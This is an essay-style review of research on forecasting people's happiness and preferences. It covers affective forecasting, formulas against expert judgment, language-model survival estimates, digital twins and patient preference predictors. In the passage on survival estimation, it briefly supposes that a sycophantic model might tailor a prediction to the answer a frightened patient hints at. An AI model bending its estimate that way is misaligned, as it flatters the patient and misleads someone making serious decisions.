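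Both camps accept that people overestimate how much an event will affect their general mood, but they disagree about how well people predict their feelings about the event itself. For a hedonist, who counts how people feel in every hour, the error about mood is the serious one. Levine and colleagues reply that intense moments matter even when they are rare. Years after the death of a child, parents may feel much as they used to on most days, but that is no reason for them to take less care of their other children.

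### Getting the size wrong and the order right

All these gaps between forecast and outcome measure absolute error. Relative accuracy is whether forecasts rank people's feelings in the right order. If one student expects to be more upset by a bad grade than another does, and is, their forecasts have relative accuracy even if both overestimated how bad they would feel. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Are We Bad at Forecasting Our Emotions?*, the psychologists Michael Mathieu and Samuel Gosling reanalysed the raw data from earlier studies for relative accuracy and reached a less damning conclusion than the usual one. The correlation between forecast and feeling was still modest, averaging 0.28 according to Levine and colleagues.

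That correlation compares people with one another. Someone making a choice needs to rank their own options, which is a different skill. Suppose Sam and an adviser each predict how much Sam will enjoy each of five Saturdays, on a scale from 0 to 10. The numbers are invented.

| Saturday | Sam's forecast | Adviser's forecast | Sam's enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hike | 10 | 6 | 7 |
| Dinner with friends | 9 | 7 | 6 |
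| Concert | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Film | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Shopping | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Sam overestimates how much he will enjoy every Saturday, by 2.8 points on average, while the adviser is off by only 0.4. But Sam ranks all five Saturdays correctly, and the adviser puts dinner ahead of the hike. If Sam has one free Saturday and follows the adviser, he will enjoy it one point less than if he had followed his own ranking.

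People do need to predict how good an option will feel when it has a drawback. Suppose the concert is a long drive away, and Sam would make the drive only for an enjoyment of 6 or more. He forecasts 8, so he goes, but his enjoyment is only 5. The user who wants to resign has the same problem, since the relief has to be large enough to make up for the lost income.

Sam still ranks his options correctly because he exaggerates everything by about the same amount. Real people's errors can be less even. In 2003 Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert studied students who were about to enter a lottery for the dormitory they would live in for the next three years. The students expected the buildings' physical features to affect their happiness more than the social life would, although when the researchers asked directly, they said social life mattered more. The Happier Lives Institute suggests that the students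 focused on the buildings because the buildings differed a lot and the social life didn't. If the students had been free to choose instead of being assigned by lottery, they might well have picked a handsome building over a friendly one. This is better evidence that people choose badly than any average overestimate, though it concerns only one kind of choice.

### Asking someone who has been there

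If people's imaginations mislead them, they could ask someone who has already had the experience. Gilbert and colleagues (2009), in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, tested this approach with five-minute speed dates. According to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*, 33 women and eight men took part. Some of the women saw a man's photograph and a short profile, which according to Time included details such as his age, height, home town and favourite film, and predicted how much they would enjoy meeting him. Others made their prediction from only a score from 1 to 100 that another woman had given her own date with the same man. Before the date, each woman also saw the information she had missed, so they all knew the same things when they met him.

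The women who had relied on a stranger's score made errors about half as large. A second experiment, in which 88 students predicted how they would feel about a peer's evaluation of them, gave a similar result. Participants in both experiments wrongly believed that information about the event itself would help them more. In a summary for the National Science Foundation, which funded their follow-up work, the researchers say they replicated the result in Korea and found a friend's report no more useful than a stranger's, although people expected it to be.

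This suggests that an outside adviser may not need special insight into a person to predict their feelings better than they can. But the experiment was small, with only 25 women making forecasts. All of them also knew the earlier woman's score before they met the man, which may have influenced how much they enjoyed the date and made forecasts based on the score look more accurate than they were.

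The bigger limit is that the women's experiences were so similar. They were all students, and everyone who met a given man had much the same five minutes. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) notes that the method fails where people's responses vary widely. Ruth can learn much less from another pharmacist who resigned to care for her father than a cruise passenger can learn from the previous one, because the other pharmacist had a different father, with a different illness, and different savings.

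The adviser also has to use the reports, because outsiders who imagine themselves in someone else's place make the usual errors. In a study of kidney dialysis that the Happier Lives Institute describes, patients rated their mood at 0.7 on a scale from −2 to 2, and healthy people rated theirs at 0.8. The healthy people predicted that they would be at −0.4 if they were patients. A language model has learned from many accounts of illness, divorce and quitting a job, but people wrote many of these from memory or while imagining something that hadn't happened yet, so the model could have learned their mistaken forecasts along with the outcomes.

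### Testing a model against the person

None of the experiments above compared people's own forecasts with those of a statistical model or a language model, which would be the most direct test. A fair comparison would require asking both the same clearly worded question.

Beating people's own forecasts on absolute error would be weak evidence of knowing what will make them happy, because a rule that predicts everyone will feel exactly as they do now can sometimes do it. Supporters of the losing candidate in Texas rated their happiness at 5.00 before the result and 5.33 a month later. On the group averages, the rule misses by 0.33 using only their current happiness, while the voters' own forecast of 4.07 missed by 1.26. The rule does worse when an event changes someone's life. It would have missed the transplant patients' improvement by 15 points, while the patients themselves missed by 10.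 It also can't help anyone choose between options, because it predicts the same feeling for all of them.

An AI that predicted people's happiness better than they did might have learned little more than that most events matter less than people expect. That would be worth telling a user who is terrified of losing a job. But to justify steering the user towards one option over another, the AI would have to be better than the user at ranking those options.

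Researchers can't easily check whether people rank their options correctly when each person experiences only one, but the dormitory lottery could help. Before the draw, each student and an AI could separately rank the dormitories by how happy that student would be in each. The lottery would then send some students to the AI's first choice for them and others to their own. If the AI's rankings were more accurate, the students who got its first choice would be happier on average a year later than those who got their own.

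## Formulas against experts, and the case the formula misses

Long before language models existed, psychologists compared human judgment with predictions from formulas. The human judge was usually an expert, such as a psychiatrist or parole officer, assessing someone else, and the formula was simple enough to work out on paper. The formulas did surprisingly well. How far this supports using AI to advise people about their lives depends on how closely the AI resembles a formula and on what it doesn't know about those people.

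### Meehl's comparison

Paul Meehl, a clinical psychologist at the University of Minnesota, collected the early comparisons of experts with formulas in his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In clinical prediction, a person weighs the facts of a case in their head. Mechanical prediction, also called actuarial prediction, follows a fixed rule or statistical formula, so everyone who enters the same facts gets the same answer. The terms describe only how the facts are combined, so a formula can include an interviewer's impression. Meehl wanted the person and the formula to have the same information. He also wanted researchers to test the formula on new cases, because a formula can fit the cases it was built from by chance.

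He found about 20 comparisons, on questions such as who would do well in college or break parole. In all but one, the formula was about as accurate as the experts or more accurate. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) later combined 136 studies of health and behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas were clearly more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts were in 6% to 16%. The rest were close to a tie. More experienced experts did no better against the formulas, and experts did worse relative to the formulas when they had interviewed the person.

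A formula can beat experts and still predict poorly. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a study of parole in Pennsylvania, where interviewers rated how prisoners were likely to behave after release. About a quarter of those released failed within a year, for example by committing a crime or absconding. None of the interviewers' ratings predicted any of the outcomes, and the largest correlation was 0.06. A formula using only three facts (the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules) reached a correlation of 0.22, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the parolees' outcomes.

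### Why simple formulas win

Experts often notice what matters but are bad at combining it into an overall judgment. In another study that Dawes and colleagues describe, pathologists rated biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, which was then untreatable, on nine features and for overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the pathologists' nine feature ratings predicted survival modestly well.

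Formulas predict better than experts partly because they give each fact the same weight every time. An expert may take a bad test result seriously on Monday and overlook a similar one on Friday. Researchers can separate an expert's judgments into random variation, a part that a weighted sum of the facts would reproduce, and a consistent remainder that might be intuition. Dawes and colleagues report that only the part a weighted sum could reproduce was related to what happened. The remainder didn't make the predictions more accurate, even though the expert applied it consistently.

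The weights themselves don't have to be very good. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes examined formulas that put every factor on a common scale and just added them up:

score = z₁ + z₂ + z₃

In data on graduate students at the University of Oregon, the admissions committee's ratings correlated at 0.19 with the faculty's later opinion of the students. A formula that imitated the committee reached 0.25, presumably because it left out the committee's inconsistency. A formula that gave equal weight to three factors, including grades and test scores, reached 0.48, with each factor measured in standard deviations above or below average. Someone who knew the subject still had to choose the factors and know whether a high or low value of each was better.

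Dawes even had a formula for happy marriages: how often a couple made love minus how often they argued. In one set of 42 couples, 28 of the 30 who called themselves happy made love more often than they argued, and all 12 unhappy couples argued more often. So a crude formula can track something close to a person's good. But the couple has to supply both numbers, and they presumably already knew whether they were happy.

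### The broken leg

Meehl thought there were times to ignore a formula, now called broken-leg cases after his example. In it, a sociologist has a formula that predicts whether a professor will make his weekly visit to the cinema tonight, based on facts such as his age and how introverted he is. The formula gives a 90% chance that he will go. Then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would now predict that he will stay at home. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are so rare that nobody in the sociologist's sample had one.

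A broken-leg case involves a rare, decisive fact that the formula leaves out. Meehl was strict about what qualified. Anyone can confirm a broken leg, and everyone knows how it affects walking. A therapist's theory that the professor unconsciously associates cinemas with his father doesn't qualify, because both the theory and its effect on tonight's plans are doubtful. Experts who override formulas usually rely on something closer to the therapist's theory.

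### When an override helps

For predictions with only two answers, overriding means reversing. Suppose an expert reverses the formula in *n* cases, and let *p* be the share of those cases in which the formula was right. The expert gains a correct answer wherever the formula was wrong and loses one wherever it was right:

change in correct answers = (1 − p)n − pn = (1 − 2p)n

The result is positive only if *p* is below one half, so the expert has to find cases where the formula is wrong more often than right, not just cases where it is less reliable than usual.

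Suppose a formula is right in 70 cases out of 100 and an expert reverses 20 of its predictions. The numbers are invented.

| How the expert chooses the 20 cases | Formula right in those 20 | Right out of 100 after reversing |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 14 | 62 |
| With some skill | 11 | 68 |
| Well enough to break even | 10 | 70 |
| Mostly real broken legs | 4 | 82 |

The expert with some skill has learned something about when the formula fails. The formula is right in only 55% of the cases this expert overrides, compared with 74% of the others. The overrides still do harm, because the formula is right in more than half of those cases, but the expert will remember the nine overrides that succeeded.

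The same condition shows how strong a new fact must be to reverse the prediction. A 90% chance that the professor goes out is odds of 9 to 1, so the fact must be more than nine times as common on evenings when he stays at home as on evenings when he goes out. A broken leg easily meets this requirement. A headache that is three times as common on his evenings at home would only lower the odds to 3 to 1, and the best prediction would still be that he goes out. This assumes that every mistake is equally bad, which is often untrue of decisions about a person's life.

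In practice, people override formulas too often. Dawes and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants had to say which baseball players had won an award. The researchers told them, correctly, that the candidate whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. Always following this rule would have given 14 right answers, but both experts and non-experts averaged fewer. The experts did worse than the non-experts, apparently because they used the rule less. A similar experiment with psychiatric diagnoses had the same result, though Dawes and colleagues admit that researchers had studied only a few such settings.

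Dawes also looked for broken-leg cases among applicants to his own department. Before the department formally adopted a rule to automatically reject applicants below a cut-off based on grades and test scores, he tested it on the next year's applicants. He told his colleagues that they would see only the applicants who passed, but secretly included any others who seemed to have a special strength not reflected in those measures. None of these was rated highly enough to have any chance of admission, because applicants above the cut-off had comparable strengths.

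Later evidence comes from American judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% did better, and seem to have relied more on relevant information the algorithm didn't have.

That fits the main exceptions in the older research. In a few medical studies, doctors beat the formula, but they had examined the patients and the formula did not include what they saw. In one, a doctor's judgment was better than APACHE-II, a scoring system for intensive care. According to Dawes and colleagues, a later version beat doctors. If an expert has information that a formula lacks, adding it to the formula may be better than letting the expert overrule the result. Where the prediction is a number, people can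 also average the expert's prediction with the formula's. A study of business forecasts, in which the managers had information that the statistical models lacked, recommended giving equal weight to the manager and the model.

### Where a language model belongs

In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), Grove and Meehl described the clinical method as informal contemplation, sometimes with discussion, and the mechanical method as an objective procedure such as an equation. A language model fits neither description well. It runs on a computer and doesn't get tired. But it takes in a case as ordinary prose, nobody has written down how much weight it gives each fact, and its answer can change when a user rewords the same facts. It can also take account of facts its developers never considered. If a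 user mentions that someone has broken a leg, the model will change its prediction about whether that person will go to the cinema.

A recent medical study ran a contest close to Meehl's, with a language model in place of the expert. *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues, 2026) turned the records of patients with one of five kinds of cancer into short written descriptions and asked GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, to predict how long each patient would live. The researchers compared its predictions with those of statistical models they had trained on the same kinds of facts about other patients from the same two groups. The language model had no special training for the task.

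It often predicted survival time nearly as accurately as the statistical model, and for prostate cancer in one group its average error was smaller, at 5.5 years against 6.6. But for every cancer in both groups, it was worse at predicting which of two patients would live longer. In that same prostate cancer group, it put about 75% of pairs in the right order, compared with 82% for the statistical model and 50% expected from guessing. Similarly, the invented adviser's estimates of how much Sam would enjoy each Saturday were closer than Sam's own, but they ranked the wrong Saturday first.

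Zambrano Chaves and colleagues also checked the model's consistency by running one group of patients through it three times. Its predictions for a given patient typically varied by only 0.23 years. That is a good result, but the written descriptions were the same each time. A frightened patient would describe their case in their own words and might hint at the answer they hoped for, and a sycophantic model might respond to the hint.

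Patients might also leave out the most useful information, for example by describing their treatment in detail but forgetting to mention the stage of their disease. When the researchers gave the model only the facts about how far a lung cancer had advanced, its average error in one group was 2.39 years, hardly worse than the 2.35 years with all the facts. With only the facts about treatment, the error was 3.00 years.

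This is a serious difficulty for personal advice, because the user often holds the decisive fact and may not think to mention it. Someone who asks whether to resign may not say that their visa depends on the job, because it seems obvious or they have forgotten. The model can take the visa into account once the user mentions it, but the user may mention it only if asked.

A medical case shows how much the search for facts can matter. MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system from Microsoft, has one language model play five doctors, one of whom looks for flaws in the others' reasoning. *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a case from Microsoft's research in which a patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and missing teeth. GPT-5 on its own concentrated on nerve problems, ordered a series of tests and missed the cause. MAI-DxO connected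 the gums and teeth with an earlier stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit, tested for vitamin C and found scurvy. The researchers chose the case to illustrate their system, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

A user who disagrees with an AI's advice is in the position of Meehl's expert. If they reject the advice because they are in a bad mood, they will probably do no better than the baseball experts. If they know about the visa and the AI has no information about it, they should reject the advice or, better, mention the visa and ask again. The AI can't always distinguish these cases, which is one reason for it to be cautious about overriding anyone.

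### How predictable lives are

Even with all the recorded facts, much of what happens to people is hard to predict. The best-known test is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) reported in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. It used data from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers had visited or telephoned the families when the children were born and at ages one, three, five and nine. The organisers gave teams this information, nearly 13,000 variables on 4,242 families, along with some of the results from age 15, and asked them to predict the rest of those results.

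There were six outcomes: the child's school grades, the child's perseverance, whether the family was short of necessities, whether it had been evicted, whether the main caregiver had lost a job and whether they had taken part in job training. The organisers scored predictions with a version of R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from guessing the average)

An R² of 1 is a perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than guessing the average for everyone. Of the 160 teams that submitted predictions, the best reached about 0.2 for grades and for shortage of necessities, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The typical error at an R² of 0.2 is only about 11% smaller than when guessing the average, and at 0.05 it is less than 3% smaller.

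Better methods alone probably wouldn't have changed the result much, even though the teams used the machine learning of 2017 and today's models are far more capable. A simple formula with four variables did almost as well as the winners, and the teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. Much of what decided these outcomes was probably missing from the data or hadn't happened yet. Dawes and colleagues give the example of which old friends a parolee happens to meet in the first few days out of prison.

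The challenge didn't ask the families for their own predictions. A mother who knows that her landlord is about to sell the building has a broken-leg fact about her chance of eviction, and no survey from six years earlier could contain it. An AI she talks to every day might hear about the sale too, so it could predict better than the teams did, but much of its advantage over them would come from what she told it.

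### Success where the answer is known

Language models have done very well on some tasks where researchers can check each answer. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the full results for MAI-DxO, a system that worked through simulated cases by asking for information and ordering tests. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), it found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians working alone found it in 36% with reference materials and 22% without. On more ordinary emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

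EconoTimes points out that the comparison did not include teams of specialists or measure whether any patient got better. The journal's cases also have a known diagnosis and a record of the facts that led to it, while a person wondering whether to leave a marriage has neither.

Forecasting is a harder test in one respect, because nobody knows the answer when the AI makes its prediction. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, a standard test. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that the best language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) compares the ten best AI forecasters on the platform Metaculus with a team of ten professionals. The professionals led by an average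 of 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 in the second quarter of 2025. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points about 94% of the time. Four of the professionals still scored higher than every AI.

These results make it reasonable to trust a good model's estimate of many facts that bear on a decision, such as what is causing an illness or whether a law is likely to pass. They don't by themselves show that it is a good judge of what someone should do. A forecaster on Metaculus eventually learns whether the event happened, so others can check the forecaster's record. If Ruth follows an AI's advice and moves near her father, nobody will find out how her life would have gone if she had stayed, and the AI's score would depend on which measure its developer chose. Even outcomes that can be checked may be hard to predict. The Fragile Families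 teams, for example, could hardly predict whether a family would be evicted.

Of these tasks, estimating survival comes about as close as any to deciding what is good for a person. Suppose a model correctly estimates that a cancer patient will probably live about 18 months with further treatment and about a year without it. One patient will want the extra six months to see a grandchild born, and another would rather spend the year at home than in hospital. The estimate is equally useful to both, but recommending a choice also requires knowing what each patient cares about.

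## Predicting a particular person's values and well-being

To test whether a model can predict what a particular person cares about, researchers give the model some information about the person, ask both the same questions, and count the person's answers as correct. They have done this for life satisfaction, social attitudes, moral choices and wishes about medical care.

### Estimating life satisfaction

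Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this kind in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*. They took 1,000 people from each of 64 countries in the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes, and turned each person's answers into a short description that included age, marital status, income, health, work, religion, country and how much freedom the person felt they had. Four models (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B) then estimated each person's life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10.

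The researchers compared the models with an ordinary regression, a formula they fitted to 80% of the respondents and tested on the rest. The regression's predictions were off by 1.37 points on average, compared with 1.57 for GPT and Llama and 1.80 for Gemma, the worst of the four models. A difference of 0.4 points is about as large as the effect of a major life event such as unemployment or marriage. The regression had an advantage because it was fitted to the satisfaction scores of thousands of other respondents, while the language models received none. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, and current ones may well do better.

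The models made their largest errors with people who rated their satisfaction at 4 or below, who are probably the people most in need of good advice. They also did worse in countries with lower incomes and less internet access, which presumably supply less of the text that models learn from. They underestimated satisfaction in Mexico, Colombia and Peru and overestimated it in Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe. Although the descriptions named the country, the models treated most countries as nearly alike. When the researchers told Claude that life satisfaction in sub-Saharan Africa is typically lower than in most other regions, its errors there shrank but didn't disappear. Its estimates for Latin America also shifted, although the added sentence didn't mention that region.

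To find out where the errors came from, Pataranutaporn and colleagues gave the models fake research papers about imaginary facts. In one set, people who listened to unicorn voices every day were more satisfied with life, and people with a dinosaur companion were less satisfied. The researchers then described people with traits that fell between these two and appeared in none of the papers, such as befriending creatures that speak in riddles or keeping an ancient dragon as a pet. The estimates from GPT, Gemma and Llama changed gradually as the wording moved from unicorns towards dinosaurs, and reversing the papers' findings reversed this pattern, but Claude's estimates barely changed.

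The researchers conclude that the models rely on similar wording rather than on understanding. The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because a sensible person who believed the papers might also guess that a pet dragon is much like a pet dinosaur. But the conclusion would explain why every model except Claude expected satisfaction to rise steeply with education, which people often write about as a mark of success. In the survey of real people, education made little difference once the researchers allowed for income, health and similar facts. The published version, *Simulating human well-being with large language models* (2025), advises against using models as substitutes for people's own reports.

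Even perfect estimates would be of limited use to someone who wants advice, because the survey records how satisfied different people were at one time. A model could correctly estimate that a divorced respondent rated their satisfaction at 6 and still be unable to predict whether a married user would be happier divorced.

### Digital twins

A description like those in the life-satisfaction study leaves out most of what makes someone unusual. Researchers have tried to fix this with digital twins, which are language models given detailed data about one person and asked to answer as that person would. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 to build twins of people who had already answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, thinking skills and economic preferences. They then asked the people and their twins the same new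 questions. The 19 studies were all preregistered, meaning their plans were fixed in advance. They involved 1,784 people and measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job.

The twins were about 75% accurate, but their answers had an average correlation of only about 0.20 with the people's answers. Peng and colleagues define accuracy for a question as:

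accuracy = 1 − (average distance between the twin's and the person's answers) / (length of the scale)

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83. Accuracy can be high while the correlation is low, as an invented question with four participants shows.

| | Own answer (1 to 7) | Twin | Generic persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 | 4 |
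| Carla | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| David | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Accuracy | | 75% | 75% |
| Correlation with own answers | | 0.22 | None |

The twins' answers are off by 1.5 points on average, a quarter of the distance from 1 to 7, so they are 75% accurate. But the twins are poor at telling the four people apart, and Carla's twin gives the lowest answer. The generic persona gives everyone a 4 and is just as accurate. It has no correlation because its answers never vary.

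Something similar happened in the real studies. Peng and colleagues compared the full twins with versions of the model that had less information and with random answers.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

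Generic personas score almost as well because many people's answers are fairly close to a typical one, and the model can guess the typical answer without knowing anything about the person. The detailed data did help it to tell people apart. Even so, the correlation is about as weak as the one between height and intelligence, according to Peng and colleagues. They found five distortions in the twins' answers:

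- Insufficient individuation: the twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, they were closer to the answers of a model with no personal information than to those of the people themselves.
- Stereotyping: the twins' answers were closer still to those of a model that had only the demographic facts.
- Representation bias: the twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.
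- Ideological bias: the twins were more inclined than the people to believe that others are fair and can be trusted, and more accepting of hiring by algorithm.
- Hyper-rationality: the twins showed knowledge that the people lacked, for example about fees and surcharges, and more often chose the answer that a careful reasoner would give.

For personal advice, stereotyping may be the most dangerous of these. If Ruth gave an AI her whole history and it still advised her as it would a typical pharmacist in her forties, she could easily believe the advice was tailored to her.

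### Longer interviews and newer models

Park, Zou and colleagues got better results with richer data in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024). An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their life story and their views on society. The participants also answered questions from the General Social Survey, a widely used American survey, took a personality test and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they answered everything again, because people don't always give the same answer twice and a model can't fairly be expected to predict their answers better than they repeat them.

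On the General Social Survey, participants repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time. A revised version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5. Given a person's interview and other survey answers, the model chose the same answer as the person 72.8% of the time, which is 92% as often as participants matched themselves. An earlier version reported about 85%, a figure other researchers still cite.

These ratios make the models look better than they are. Always choosing the most common answer is right 59.3% of the time, which is already 75% of people's own consistency. It is more informative to ask how far the model gets from that simple guess towards the retest score:

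(72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 0.67

The interview and survey together closed about two thirds of the gap. A model given only demographic facts scored 60.4% and closed almost none of it. These percentages can't be compared with the 75% in Peng's study, which gave partial credit for near misses.

The interviews didn't help predict choices in the economic games, in which people decided how much money to share with others or entrust to them. None of the models that relied on personal information in the prompt predicted these choices more closely than guessing the average for everyone. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves without showing how they act when money or reputation is at stake. If so, a model that learns about users mainly from their written self-descriptions will repeat their misconceptions about themselves. Richer data roughly halved most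 of the distortions found in earlier studies, but hyper-rationality in the games stayed the same.

Other recent studies suggest that the relevance of the data matters a lot. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built digital twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey and tested them on 183 questions withheld from the twins. The best accuracy was 78.8%, and the best correlation was 0.59, about three times the figure in Peng's study. Adding more data kept improving the predictions, but by smaller and smaller amounts. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found that twins given a selection of facts closely related to personality predicted people's answers to personality questions nearly as well as twins given all the available data. But on single questions from tests of judgment and decision-making, the correlations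 between the twins' answers and people's answers were mostly below 0.30.

Someone's survey answers about work, money and health give many clues to how they would answer a held-back question on the same subjects. Peng's participants faced new situations, where their earlier answers were less useful. Peng and colleagues also tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the highest correlation they got was 0.23, from GPT-4.1 at a different setting. Stronger models have come out since, so this may change. Ruth's decision looks more like Peng's new situations, because she has never had to choose between her career and a dying parent, and what she has told an AI about her work or her holidays may have no bearing on it.

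Models can also fail to predict a person's decisions when they have relevant examples. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), researchers showed language models 20 of one person's decisions about which patient should receive a kidney, and asked them to predict that person's other decisions. The examples improved the predictions little or not at all. A small neural network trained on the same 20 decisions was right 82% of the time, or 76% in a version that allowed for indecision. The examples therefore contained useful information about the person's values that the language models failed to use.

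### Patients who cannot speak for themselves

The participants in all these studies could have told the model their answers. Predictions are more useful when someone can't, for example because they are in a coma. If the patient left no instructions, doctors in most American states ask a surrogate to decide for them. The surrogate, usually a close relative, is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen.

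Surrogates, who make medical decisions for patients who can't, are often wrong about which treatments the patient would want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises a 2006 review of 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The patients, who could still decide, said which treatments they would want in imagined situations, such as resuscitation after a severe stroke. Their surrogates separately guessed the answers and were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates the patients had chosen were no more accurate than relatives the law would appoint, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy. In several studies, doctors were less accurate than surrogates.

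Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a simple rule, in the spirit of Meehl's formulas, that used no information about the individual patient. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it. In the situations where the rule and the surrogates could be compared, which were probably easier than average, the rule was right 78.5% of the time. The surrogates, most of whom had presumably known the patient for years, were right 78.4% of the time.

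In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more refined version, the Patient Preference Predictor. It would use large surveys to estimate a patient's preferences from facts such as age, religion and education. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) describes three roles Rid and Wendler imagined for it. It could inform the discussion between doctors and relatives, set a default that a surrogate may reject, or set a stronger default that may be rejected only for compelling reasons.

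Starke and colleagues ran the first working test of such a predictor in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). They used machine learning, though not a language model, on survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. The predictions were right up to 70.6% of the time. Three versions, including one that used only demographic facts, were more accurate than the participants' partners.

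### The dispute over a personalised predictor

Some critics object to the whole approach because it decides a patient's treatment by what similar people want. They argue that even a correct prediction doesn't respect the patient's own reasons. In reply, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed training a language model on material from the individual patient, such as emails, blog posts and medical records. Doctors and relatives could then ask the model what the patient would want.

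Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a personalised patient preference predictor (P4) fails no matter what record the patient has left. If a patient once wrote to a friend that she would never want to live on a ventilator, her family can read that message and don't need a model trained on it. The model is also a worse source than the message, because training strips out whom she was writing to, when, and whether she was joking.

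If the patient never wrote anything relevant, the model will still give an answer, perhaps in her own style, but based on patterns in other people's writing. Marchegiani imagines a model that predicts a patient would refuse life support because she orders Chinese food and watches horror films. Even if the prediction were right, it would rely on what similar people want, which a personalised model was supposed to avoid. The family could not easily tell such a guess from a prediction based on her own views. Marchegiani therefore proposes a search tool that finds relevant passages in the patient's own words, shows their date and context, sorts them for and against the treatment, and leaves the decision to the family and doctors.

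The argument works well when people have left a clear statement or no evidence at all, but much of what they leave behind lies in between. A patient may have written about her pride in living alone, her anger at how long her mother spent in hospital and her hope of seeing a grandson graduate. None of these passages shows whether she would want a ventilator, so someone still has to weigh them together. Park and colleagues found that their interviews contained the answer to only about one survey question in ten, but gave some basis for inferring it in about four in ten. For example, the model could infer that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

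Marchegiani could reply that this inference also depends on what is true of most students. But a daughter who guesses her mother's wishes also relies partly on what she knows about other people, and few would say this disqualifies her. The search tool has a weakness too, since it leaves relatives to combine the passages, and they are wrong about a third of the time. But it lets them see the evidence, which seems worth some loss of accuracy when the decision could end a life.

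Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, answer other critics of their proposal. They concede that they have not yet finished and tested a detailed prototype, and that a language model's answer can change with the wording of the question. But they point out that people are also sensitive to wording, and that surrogates often find these decisions very stressful. They think critics should compare the tool with the relatives who would otherwise have to guess. They also discuss a suggestion that the model draft someone's instructions while that person can still correct them. This avoids much of Marchegiani's objection, because the patient could see the model's guesses and cross out the wrong ones.

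Nobody can fully check a prediction about a patient who has lost the ability to decide. The patient may die, and one who recovers may have changed their mind because of the illness. So Earp and colleagues recommend testing predictors on people who can still answer, as researchers have done with surrogates. But according to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, a review of earlier studies found that about 30% of patients' wishes about end-of-life care change unpredictably, though most stay stable. A predictor that perfectly matched what patients said last year would therefore be wrong about some of them today.

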